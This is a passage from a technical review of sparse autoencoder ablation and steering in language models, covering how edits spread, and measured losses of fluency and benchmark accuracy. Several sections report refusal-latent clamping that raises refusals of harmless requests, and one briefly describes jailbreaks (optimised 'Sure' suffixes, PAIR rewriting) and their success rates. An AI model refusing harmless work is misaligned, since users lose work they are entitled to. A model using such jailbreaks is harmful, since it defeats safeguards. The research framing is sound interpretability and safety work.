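In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the activation was (3.3, 4.1), the latent contributed (3, 4) and the error was (0.3, 0.1). Ablating the latent leaves (0.3, 0.1) if the error stays in and (0, 0) if it doesn't. With the error kept, the reading along the latent's direction, meaning the activation's dot product with a unit vector in that direction, is still 0.26, because the latent's contribution was too small by that amount in that direction.

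Hoang and colleagues use both forms. Their accuracy tests keep the error, while their comparisons of token scores leave it out. Both forms subtract the same vector, but from different starting points, so their results can differ in a nonlinear network.

An ablation's effect also depends on which tokens it is applied to. Hoang and colleagues' accuracy tests edit the activation only at the last token of the prompt, so later layers can still get the same information from earlier tokens through attention. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies an image encoder, subtracts the latent's contribution from every token of the image.

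### Values other than zero

Zero is only one possible replacement value. The table compares zero ablation with other edits for a latent that is active on 1% of tokens and has a value of 8 whenever it is active, so its mean value m is 0.08. All the edits keep the reconstruction error and apply to every token, and the latent's decoder direction has unit length.

| Edit | Edited activation | Change along dᵢ where the value is 8 | Change along dᵢ where the latent is silent |
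|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | x − fᵢdᵢ | −8 | None |
| Mean ablation | x + (m − fᵢ)dᵢ | −7.92 | +0.08 |
| Resample ablation, with value r from a random input | x + (r − fᵢ)dᵢ | −8 in 99% of draws, otherwise none | None in 99% of draws, otherwise +8 |
| Optimal ablation, with the constant c that does least damage | x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ | c − 8 | c |
| Clamping to −4 | x − (4 + fᵢ)dᵢ | −12 | −4 |
| Steering by −4 | x − 4dᵢ | −4 | −4 |
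| Projecting the direction out | x − (x·dᵢ)dᵢ | Minus the whole reading | Minus any reading that is present |

Mean ablation is nearly the same as zero ablation here because the latent is rarely active in the texts used to compute the mean, so its mean is close to zero. If the experimenter instead averages only over prompts on which the latent is always active at about 8, the mean is also about 8, and mean ablation does almost nothing.

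Clamping can push different tokens in opposite directions. A clamp at 4 lowers the latent's value on tokens where it was 8 and raises it on tokens where it was 0. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, avoids this by adding the same multiple of the decoder direction in every context. A negative clamp always lowers the latent's value, but it also changes tokens where the latent is inactive, unless the experimenter skips them.

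Projection affects silent tokens for a different reason. Other latents, the offset b and the reconstruction error can all have components along dᵢ. For example, suppose latent i is silent on a token, but another latent has value 10 and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with dᵢ. That latent adds 3 to the activation's component along dᵢ. Projection removes this 3, which also reduces the component along the other latent's direction by 0.9. However, projection leaves nothing along dᵢ for later layers to use, whereas zero ablation can leave some.

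### What the choice of value measures

Before SAEs were common, researchers debated which value should replace an ablated activation, mainly for attention heads and whole layers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation "slightly more principled" than zero ablation, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise describes zero as arbitrary to the model. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero ablation was so aggressive that the researchers had to keep more components to preserve the model's performance.

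Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of the information that the original value carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information. The new value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with the rest of the activation in a way that never occurred in training. Any replacement that ignores the input deletes all of the component's information, so if one such replacement does more damage than another, the difference must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore start from the mean and use gradient descent to search for the constant that does the least damage.

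They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their reasoning, spoofing accounted for nearly nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation.

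The components in that experiment were attention heads and feed-forward blocks, whose outputs are hardly ever zero. A sparse latent is zero on most tokens, so setting it to zero should be less disruptive. However, zero may still be unusual in context. A Golden Gate Bridge latent is rarely zero on the words "Golden Gate Bridge", and ablating it there leaves the latents for San Francisco, bridges and tourism active without it.

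Heimersheim and Nanda prefer copying activations from a second prompt. Replacing values from "The Colosseum is in" with values from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of question. This usually keeps the model closer to activations it normally produces. It also measures something narrower than ablation, since a latent that responds equally to both prompts appears to have no effect. Li and Janson add that the second prompt's value can still carry useful information about the first prompt, so the replacement may not delete everything.

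### How removing one latent can switch off another

Suppose a latent has value 8, and its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a second direction. The latent contributes 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 to the reading along the second direction. If that reading was 3, ablating the latent lowers it to 0.6.

Suppose an SAE at a later layer has a latent that responds to this second direction and has a JumpReLU threshold of 1. The ablation lowers the latent's reading from 3 to 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the latent switches off and its value drops to zero, even though the experimenter didn't select it. An ablation can also switch a latent on. If the cosine similarity is −0.3, the ablation raises the reading by 2.4, so a latent with a reading of 0.5 rises to 2.9, above the threshold.

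A similarity of 0.3 is high. At 0.02, which is typical of random directions in Gemma 2 2B, removing a latent with value 8 would shift the reading by less than 0.2. But a dictionary has thousands of latents, and some will be close enough to their thresholds for a small shift to turn them on or off.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often this happens with TopK SAEs, where the threshold on each token is the score of the weakest selected latent. The experiments used five public pairs of SAEs on small Pythia models, each pair covering two neighbouring layers. Zeroing one latent in the first SAE changed which latents were active in the second in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing the latent's value by a tenth still changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases. When zeroing changed the selection, the latents that entered or left it accounted for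 73% to 84% of the squared change in latent values.

The effect of zeroing a latent depends on the type of SAE. With a pair of ReLU SAEs, zeroing a latent moved at least one later latent across zero in 69% of cases, but these crossings made up only 5% of the squared change. A ReLU latent fades gradually to zero instead of dropping there at once from a cutoff, as a TopK latent does.

These switches occur only in the dictionary's description of the later layer, because the language model has no TopK rule there. In the example, the model's activation has moved by 2.4 along one direction, and whether this matters depends on how later layers use that direction. In Li's results, a method that correctly predicted which latents would enter or leave was worse at predicting how the model's choice of verb form would change than a method that ignored these switches. When Li decoded the entering and leaving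 latents back into an activation, the resulting change was larger than the one that had occurred in the model. Counts of affected latents can therefore overstate how much an ablation disrupts the model.

### The first-order account

The overlap example leaves out what the layers between the two SAEs do. A more general estimate uses derivatives. Let uⱼ(x) be the value of a later latent as a function of the activation x. Duan gives a first-order formula for steering, which becomes a formula for ablation if the steering strength is −fᵢ:

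Δuⱼ ≈ −fᵢ ∇uⱼ(x)·dᵢ

The effect is large if the ablated latent has a high value and its decoder direction lines up with the gradient ∇uⱼ(x), along which the later latent increases fastest. The same reasoning gives the change in the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token:

Δlogits ≈ −fᵢ J(x)dᵢ

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation.

The residual stream carries the change of −fᵢdᵢ directly to later layers, as in the overlap example. Those layers also compute different outputs from the altered activation, and attention can carry these differences to later tokens.

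Because J depends on x, the same edit can favour different words in different contexts. Duan's steering experiments show this. For each latent, Duan added the same vector in every context and compared the change in logits in each context with the latent's average change. In the groups of latents tested on fresh text, the mean absolute cosine similarity was 0.80 to 0.88 for Pythia-70M and 0.54 to 0.61 for GPT-2 small, but only 0.17 to 0.22 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. So in the two larger models, a latent's average effect is a poor guide to its effect in any one context.

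### Where the approximation fails

Thresholds cause the most obvious errors in the gradient's predictions. In the overlap example, the gradient predicts that the second latent will fall from 3 to 0.6, but it actually falls to 0. For the latent that starts below its threshold and switches on, the gradient predicts no change. Li measured each prediction's error relative to the true change, so predicting no change scores 1. For one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, the usual first-order method had a median error of 0.74. Using the same derivatives to update every latent's score, then applying the TopK rule again, reduced the median error to 0.12. Most of the error in predicting latent values therefore came from ignoring the threshold, and a smaller part came from curvature in the language model.

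Curvature matters more for predictions about the model's output. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many replacements at once instead of running the model for each one. If M is a measure of the output and δ is the change to the activation, then

M(x + δ) − M(x) = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where the matrix H describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. For ablation, δ is −fᵢdᵢ, so the first term grows in proportion to the latent's value and the second in proportion to its square.

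For example, suppose a latent has value 1, the first-order term is −0.1, and the second-order term is a negligible +0.005. At a value of 8, the terms are −0.8 and +0.32, so the effect is about −0.48 and the first-order estimate is too large by two-thirds. Gradient estimates are therefore least reliable for strong latents.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, and hardly any from the nonlinearity of the edited component. Curvature measured across the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Adding the second-order term in several small steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. They did not measure the additional error from an SAE's encoder, which Li's experiments address.

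Attention can also make gradient estimates inaccurate. Attention weights come from a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights adding up to 1, and it is almost flat when a weight is close to 0 or 1. *AtP* (2024) identifies this saturation as a cause of missed effects. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight α becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/α), which is about 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. A rise of this size takes the weight to about 0.5, but a linear estimate predicts only 0.008. Such cases may be uncommon in ordinary patching. When the same researchers froze the attention weights, replacing the whole activation still had 90% of its usual effect.

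The approximation's accuracy varies between studies. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects for connections between components and found an R² of only 0.27, with the estimates about twice as large as the true effects. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) found that estimates for SAE latents were accurate except in the first feed-forward layer and the early residual stream. The error may also be concentrated in a few places, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of it to four components in GPT-2. For small models, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses integrated gradients, an estimate that takes more computation and averages the gradient along the path from the original value to the new one.

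### Why the text can become less fluent

Several mechanisms could turn these changes into worse text. Some have experimental support, but the experiments mostly measure latents or task accuracy, so the link to fluency is often conjecture.

The simplest explanation is that a latent's direction can overlap with directions that later layers use for grammar or word choice, so removing it disturbs those too. Duan tested part of this by measuring how crowded each decoder direction was, meaning how similar it was to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. In GPT-2 small, steering with more crowded latents tended to change more latents at a later layer, with a rank correlation of 0.47. But in Pythia-70M, predictions from the dictionary's geometry alone had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the number of later latents that changed. These experiments support overlap as a cause of collateral change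 in some models, but they added directions instead of removing them and did not measure fluency, so overlap's contribution to lost fluency is untested.

A latent may also have a general function that its label does not describe. Besides the nine TopK latents for the labelling task, Hoang and colleagues selected five for copying a word from earlier in the prompt, and ablating these five reduced copying accuracy from 100% to 65.1%. The reported overlap implies that the two sets shared four latents, so ablating the nine to stop the labelling would also remove four of the five selected for copying. Hoang and colleagues did not measure whether ablating the latents for one task impairs the other, but this seems likely.

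In their control experiments, ablating the matched latents also lowered average accuracy, by 1.3 to 7.9 percentage points depending on the task and the SAE. Removing frequently active latents therefore hurts performance somewhat even when nobody selected them for the task. This is good evidence that ablation can damage general operations, though again the researchers measured accuracy, not fluency.

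Absorption is a more specific reason an ablation can remove too much. Zeroing a specific latent also removes any general feature that latent has absorbed. Chanin and colleagues showed this for spelling in their experiment with the latent for "short". A topic latent could likewise have absorbed part of a grammatical feature, but whether removing that part noticeably reduces fluency is conjecture.

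An edit can also produce activations outside the range that occurred in training. The clearest evidence comes from other kinds of intervention. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding random noise to key words with replacing those words with similar ones. On a factual recall task in GPT-2 XL, the most important layers appeared two to five times as important under noise as under word replacement. In GPT-2 small, noise also largely erased the attention pattern of a head that normally detects repeated names, and this helpful head then appeared harmful on two of the measures. Zhang and Nanda say their evidence that noise pushes the model out of its usual range is tentative.

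Among SAE edits, spoofing is most plausible for negative clamps and strong amplification. Clamping an ordinary latent to −4 adds a contribution that the latent never makes in the dictionary. If another latent points the opposite way, the clamp is equivalent to switching that one on at 4, which may insert a different concept. Zero ablation is milder, but it can still leave an unusual combination of latents. Li and Janson's results make spoofing a reasonable hypothesis for SAE edits, but they don't establish how large the effect is for a single latent.

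Normalisation can spread the change to directions that do not overlap with the latent. Most transformers rescale the activation to a standard size before each layer processes it. Suppose an activation has length 10 and consists of a latent's contribution of length 8 and, at right angles to it, a remainder of length 6. Ablation leaves only the remainder, and rescaling then makes every part of it 67% larger than it would have been without the ablation. If the whole activation had length 100, removing the same contribution would enlarge the remainder by only 0.3%.

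Normalisation should therefore matter most when a latent makes up much of the activation, or when the experimenter ablates many latents together. Hoang and colleagues list the final normalisation as one step that could make a latent's effect vary between contexts, but they did not test it separately. Zhang and Wang treat normalisation as close to linear in its usual range, which would limit its effect for small edits. Its contribution to lost fluency is conjecture until an experiment isolates it, which could be done by holding the rescaling factors at their values from the unedited run.

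Finally, errors may build up as the model generates text. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next one, so an odd word can lead to others even if the edit has little effect on any single prediction. If an ablation independently caused an odd word at 1% of positions, a passage of 200 tokens would have an 87% chance of containing at least one. At 0.1%, the chance would be 18%. If each odd word made another more likely, errors would build up faster than they would if they were independent.

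The experiments by Li, Duan and Hoang and colleagues measure the immediate effect of an edit on a given text, so they cannot detect this build-up. A direct test would compare the edited model's perplexity on human-written text with the quality of the text it generates. If the perplexity barely changed but the generated text got worse as it grew longer, build-up would be a likely cause.

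## Measured losses of fluency and capability

Researchers look for side effects in four main ways. They compute the edited model's perplexity on ordinary text, have another language model rate the coherence of its writing, test its knowledge on a benchmark, or count how often it refuses harmless requests. An edit can look harmless by one measure and severely damaging by another.

### What each measure can miss

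Perplexity averages over every token in human-written text, so it can hide severe damage to a few of them. If an edit raises the loss by 3 nats on 1% of tokens and leaves the others unchanged, the model gives the correct token at those positions about a twentieth of its former probability, yet the average loss rises by only 0.03 nats and perplexity by 3%. Perplexity on human text also doesn't measure whether errors build up as the model continues its own writing. It varies with the choice of text, too. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (*Breaking Bad Tokens*, 2025) studied ways to make models less toxic and decided against using perplexity because it can be unusually high on prompts designed to provoke toxic replies.

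They instead used GPT-4o-mini to rate each output as incoherent (0), somewhat incoherent (1) or coherent (2). Its ratings were fairly consistent over three runs, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, but this doesn't show that people would agree with them. Coherent text can also be false. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified a philosophy latent in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and its output then stated that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

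Benchmarks can catch errors of that kind. The most common is MMLU, which has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, so guessing scores about 25%. GSM8K has school maths problems that the model must solve in writing, so guessing scores close to zero. But a lower score can mean either that the model has lost knowledge or that it no longer answers in the required format. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a refusal latent in Llama 3.1 8B at 8, the model scored 1.7% on MMLU. A model that had forgotten everything but still guessed among the options would score about 25%, so this one probably rarely gave a valid answer.

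XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The refusal rate can stay the same while the model's other abilities collapse. With the same Llama latent clamped at 4, the model refused 8.0% of the harmless questions, the same as before the edit, but its GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.9% to 0.15%. The judge counted any attempt at an answer as compliance, even if it was inaccurate or irrelevant.

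### Zeroing and subtracting latents

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge of biology from the chat versions of Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Setting biology latents to zero was ineffective, but scaling their values negatively worked for some of the questions. Scaling just one latent this way could be enough, with minimal side effects in other subjects.

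Negative scaling changes an activation more than ablation does. If a latent has a value of 8, multiplying it by −2 gives −16, a change three times as large as setting it to zero. The side effects of negative scaling therefore don't show what ablation would do.

When Farrell and colleagues edited several latents at once to unlearn several topics, the side effects were at least as large as those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. That technique uses no dictionary and fine-tunes the model so that its activations on dangerous subjects become useless. They conclude that either the SAEs or the edits would have to improve before editing latents could compete with fine-tuning.

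Goyal and colleagues tested both zero ablation and subtraction on the same task. They ran a sequence of profane and derogatory words through SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, selected the latents that were active on the most words, and discarded any whose labels were unrelated to toxicity. This left three to eight latents per layer. The models then continued 1,199 prompts by up to 20 tokens each, and an automated detector scored the continuations for toxicity.

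Zero ablation lowered the average toxicity score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 small and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma 2 2B. It had at most a moderate effect on fluency. DPO, which fine-tunes the model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, reduced toxicity more in both models.

Goyal and colleagues subtracted a multiple of one latent's decoder direction from every token. At a strength of 1, that multiple is the latent's highest activation in the SAE's training data. If the highest activation is 10, a strength of 2.5 subtracts 25 times the direction. Ablation would subtract at most about 10 times the direction, and nothing on tokens where the latent is inactive.

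Subtracting one latent's direction at layer 5 of GPT-2 brought toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2 and above, but nearly all of the model's output was already incoherent at a strength of 1.5. Incoherent text is rarely toxic, so part of this reduction probably comes from damage to the model. In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, the toxicity score fell to 0.11 at a strength of 2.5, while fluency stayed about the same as without the edit.

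Neither model lost much accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. The largest drops, both at a strength of 2.5, were about 6% for GPT-2 on a set of yes-or-no questions and about 2% for Gemma on a test of logical inference. Goyal and colleagues infer that the edit preserves GPT-2's knowledge but makes it worse at choosing replacements for the suppressed words.

The benchmarks are weak evidence that the models remain fluent and capable after feature ablation. They mostly compare the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answers, which doesn't test its writing. GPT-2 small also scores close to guessing on several of these tests, so it has little accuracy to lose. The evidence for Gemma is better, though informal. After subtraction on selected tokens, its chat version could still explain why racial slurs are harmful, and the main difference was that it garbled or censored some of the offensive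 words.

Languages are a convenient test of selectivity because the same sentences can be written in many of them. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same sentences in ten languages through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each latent by its mean value on one language minus its mean value on the other nine. For example, a latent in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B had a mean of 16.5 on Chinese, 4.7 on Japanese, 2.5 on Korean and zero on English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Its score for Chinese was about 15.4.

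Removing the two top-scoring latents for a language raised cross-entropy loss far more on text in that language than on text in the others, though the size of the effect varied greatly between layers. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, one of the two top French latents was also a top Spanish latent, which explains why removing the French pair also raised the loss on Spanish in some layers. Averaging the loss over all the other languages partly hides such damage to a related language.

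The edit that Deng and colleagues call an ablation projects each latent's direction out of the activation, so it can also change tokens on which the latent is inactive. They measured side effects only as loss on existing text, which doesn't show whether the model could still write well or answer questions in the other languages.

### Amplifying latents

O'Brien and colleagues wanted Phi-3 Mini to refuse more harmful requests. They asked it for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, recorded which latents were active while it refused, and clamped each one to see which increased refusals on other harmful prompts. The best one, latent 22373, belonged to a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents at layer 6. They clamped it at 10 or 12 and kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place. The refusal rates in the table come from WildGuard, a test set that includes jailbreaks. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of common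 misconceptions. The last two rows show alternatives that don't use a dictionary.

| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Latent clamped at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Latent clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |
| Safety prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |
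| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 63.8% | 69.1% |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased the model's refusal rate by 5 percentage points on harmful requests and 28 points on harmless ones. It also cut GSM8K accuracy by 34 points.

The MMLU scores understate the damage because they include lucky guesses. If the model picks one of the four options at random whenever it can't answer a question, a score of 68.8% means it can answer 58% of the questions, and a score of 36.0% means it can answer only 15%. However, the edited model chose option C far more often than the others, so its guesses were not evenly spread.

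O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal does not explain the lower scores. Accuracy fell in all the main groups of MMLU subjects, including mathematics. Amplifying the philosophy latent could reduce benchmark scores even more than amplifying the refusal latent, so the problem isn't specific to safety. They also multiplied the refusal latent's value on each token instead of fixing it at a constant. MMLU accuracy still fell sharply once the multiplier exceeded 500.

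Larger models can lose abilities as well. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes tests of 29 latents, most related to social bias or politics, from the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers added a constant multiple of each latent's direction, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 latents, MMLU accuracy changed little between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives a similar range for PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research.

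Unexpectedly, latents with such different themes had the same usable range. One possible reason is that the loss of accuracy depends mostly on how far the edit moves the activation, and less on the direction of the move.

A strength within this range can still have unwanted effects. The researchers measured social bias with BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers. Raising the strength of a "gender bias awareness" latent from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, perhaps because the model brought gender into its answers more often. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the latent doesn't necessarily respond to text about age. In a test of political opinions, an anti-abortion latent increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent for immigrants taking jobs from native workers increased it by only 3.9%.

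Some of the broader effects were useful. Steering a latent for "multiple perspectives and balance" at a strength of 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. Anthropic cautions that the estimates are noisy because the model answered each question only ten times. The steering covered the user's question as well as the model's reply, so it may have changed how the model understood the question.

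Written output can deteriorate in ways that a multiple-choice test doesn't detect. In an example from the appendix, the researchers asked Claude to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "she" and some with "he". With the gender bias latent at 5, it gave one ending with "she" and commented that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, outside the usable range, it ignored the sentence and rambled about women in elementary teaching.

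Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that edits several latents at once. The user describes a behaviour, such as "be humorous", and the tool generates examples with and without it, finds the latents that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each latent. Sprejer and colleagues tested 14 behaviours on 171 MMLU questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and told the models to write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour. In the control, the models received the questions with no behaviour requested.

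| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | Control | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama-8B | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama-8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama-8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama-70B | Control | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama-70B | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama-70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
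| Llama-70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

The results behind these averages vary widely by behaviour. On Llama-8B, steering towards conciseness left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering towards humour lowered it to 32.2% and towards an educational style to 24.7%, about the level of guessing. Most of the behaviours that did little damage were ones that answers to exam questions already show, such as being diplomatic.

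Sprejer and colleagues found that less coherent responses were also less accurate, and argue from this that Auto Steer disrupts the model's reasoning as well as its style. However, the correlation was only about 0.30, and part of it comes from the scoring. They counted a response as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, even if the reasoning was correct, and incoherent responses often lacked the tag.

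### Comparison with prompts and other activation edits

An SAE edit could do damage because the dictionary reconstructs activations badly, the chosen latent has a poor direction, or any large change to an activation is disruptive. The experiments on Phi-3 Mini help separate these causes.

O'Brien and colleagues replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and left every latent at its natural value. MMLU accuracy fell from 68.8% to 66.5%, while scores on TruthfulQA and GSM8K rose slightly. The reconstruction error therefore can't explain a drop to 36.0% on MMLU, especially since the refusal experiments kept the error in place.

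Attention steering provides a comparison that doesn't use a dictionary. Here it made selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, give more weight to the safety instructions in the prompt. The model refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate as it did with the latent clamped at 10, and scored nearly the same on MMLU and GSM8K, but it refused more harmless requests. At this level of refusal, the SAE edit did no more damage overall than another strong intervention inside the model.

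Plain steering vectors have side effects too. To make a model continue a text in a different language, Deng and colleagues took the difference between its mean activations on the two languages and added this vector at every token. In a second version, they added the vector only at tokens where latents for the first language were active, and at three layers instead of one. For Gemma 2 2B, averaging their results over nine source languages shows that both versions succeeded about 89% of the time. The loss on other languages was 4.9 nats with the plain vector and 4.2 with the selective one, so the selective version had roughly half the perplexity.

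The dictionary reduced the damage in this case by determining where the edit applied. The vector itself came from ordinary activations. Deng and colleagues did not report the unedited model's loss alongside these figures, so the figures don't show how much damage remained.

Prompting looks much safer on benchmarks. In the Phi-3 Mini experiment, a safety prompt lowered the MMLU score by less than one point and slightly improved the other two scores. However, it raised refusals of harmful requests by only 11 points, while clamping the latent at 10 raised them by 32. Prompting also had little effect in the comparison by Sprejer and colleagues. On Llama-70B, it raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, so it is unsurprising that it did no damage. AxBench is better evidence for prompting because its score also counts the strength of the intended effect.

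The requested behaviours probably did not cause the loss of accuracy in the Auto Steer experiment. On Llama-8B, combining Auto Steer with a prompt produced more of the requested behaviour than Auto Steer alone, yet accuracy and coherence were higher. If being humorous or emotional made the answers worse, the combination should have scored lower than Auto Steer alone.

Prompts can also change answers on unrelated topics. In the appendix to Anthropic's study, Claude gave anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when told that it generally supported abortion rights and 51.5% of the time when told that it generally opposed abortion, though neither prompt mentioned immigration. Durmus concludes that both steering and prompting can affect topics they were not aimed at. The anti-abortion latent may therefore affect answers about immigration because the model has learned to associate the two opinions,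 and a better dictionary would not necessarily remove that effect.

These comparisons suggest that much of the damage comes from making a large change to the activation, whatever the source of the direction, but they don't rule out a contribution from the dictionary. A direct test would steer the same model with an SAE latent and with a difference-in-means vector, adjust both to have the same effect on the target behaviour, and then compare benchmark scores and generated text.

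### Strength, model size and choice of latent

Strength has the clearest effect. O'Brien and colleagues also clamped a refusal latent in Llama 3.1 8B at several values, again with refusal rates from WildGuard:

| Clamped value | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1.0 | 67.5% | 5.4% | 66.8% | 83.9% |
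| 1.5 | 72.8% | 6.9% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
| 2.0 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3.0 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| 4.0 | 84.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 0.4% |

At settings up to 1.5, the edit raised refusals of harmful requests by 13 points, lowered MMLU accuracy by about 2 points and did not reduce GSM8K accuracy. Going from 2.5 to 3.0 added only 2 points of refusals, while GSM8K accuracy collapsed. MMLU accuracy fell more gradually, probably because its answers are single letters, whereas a maths solution runs to many tokens and one mistake can make the final answer wrong.

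The usable range of clamp values also depends on the purpose. Some jailbreaks append a computer-optimised string of characters that makes the model begin with "Sure" instead of a refusal. Clamping two refusal latents in Phi-3 Mini at 4 cut the success rate of such attacks from 54% to 13%, while MMLU fell by only 3 points and GSM8K rose slightly. Against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, clamping one of these latents at 4 lowered the success rate only from 91% to 87%. Clamping it at 12 lowered the rate to 10%, but the model's benchmark scores had already collapsed at that value.

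None of these numbers carries over to another model. O'Brien and colleagues give raw latent values, Goyal and colleagues give multiples of the latent's maximum, and Anthropic uses its own steering factor. A value of 4 had a mild effect on Phi-3 Mini but severely damaged Llama 3.1 8B. Sprejer and colleagues tested only Auto Steer's default strength, so a weaker setting might have kept some of the requested behaviour with less damage.

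Larger models seem to tolerate edits better, but the evidence is confounded. Auto Steer raised the behaviour score by 0.56 on Llama-8B and by 0.48 on Llama-70B, while coherence fell by 2.3 points on the smaller model and 1.1 on the larger. However, the two models come from different Llama releases, and the default strength may have been relatively weaker for the larger one. Gemma 2 2B also stayed fluent at strengths that ruined GPT-2 small's fluency, but its SAEs used JumpReLU and GPT-2's used ReLU. Isolating the effect of model size would require testing the same type of SAE on several sizes of one model, with edits of the same length relative to the activation.

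The choice of latent can matter as much as how strongly it is clamped. O'Brien and colleagues tested two refusal latents in Llama 3.1 8B and found a clamped value for each at which the model refused 76.5% of harmful requests. At those values, the model scored 76.6% on GSM8K with one latent and 38.9% with the other, while its MMLU scores were almost equal, at 63.4% and 62.0%. Testing only on MMLU would therefore have made the two latents look about equally safe to clamp.

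Clamping several latents may offer no advantage. With both of its refusal latents clamped to 12, Phi-3 Mini refused 98.8% of harmful requests but also 90.3% of harmless ones, and its GSM8K score fell to 8.3%. However, a single latent may not be enough if the dictionary has split the concept across several. In Gemma 2 2B, subtracting the best latent from a dictionary of 65,000 latents left toxicity 0.062 higher, on average, than subtracting the best one from a dictionary of 16,000. Goyal and colleagues removed most of this difference by subtracting the directions of all the toxic latents in the larger dictionary, without reducing fluency.

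### Gaps in the evidence on ablation

Most of the severe damage in these studies comes from amplification or strong subtraction. Only Goyal and colleagues directly measured fluency after zero ablation, rating 250 sampled outputs of at most 20 tokens. Errors have little room to build up in such short passages. The models were GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, so the results are weak evidence about models the size of Llama-70B or Claude.

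Zero ablation also seems to do little damage partly because it often barely changes the target behaviour. It failed to remove the biology knowledge that Farrell and colleagues targeted, and it reduced toxicity less than strong subtraction did. Its side effects should be compared with those of edits that change the target behaviour equally. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal latent also did little damage when the value was low enough to have only a modest effect.

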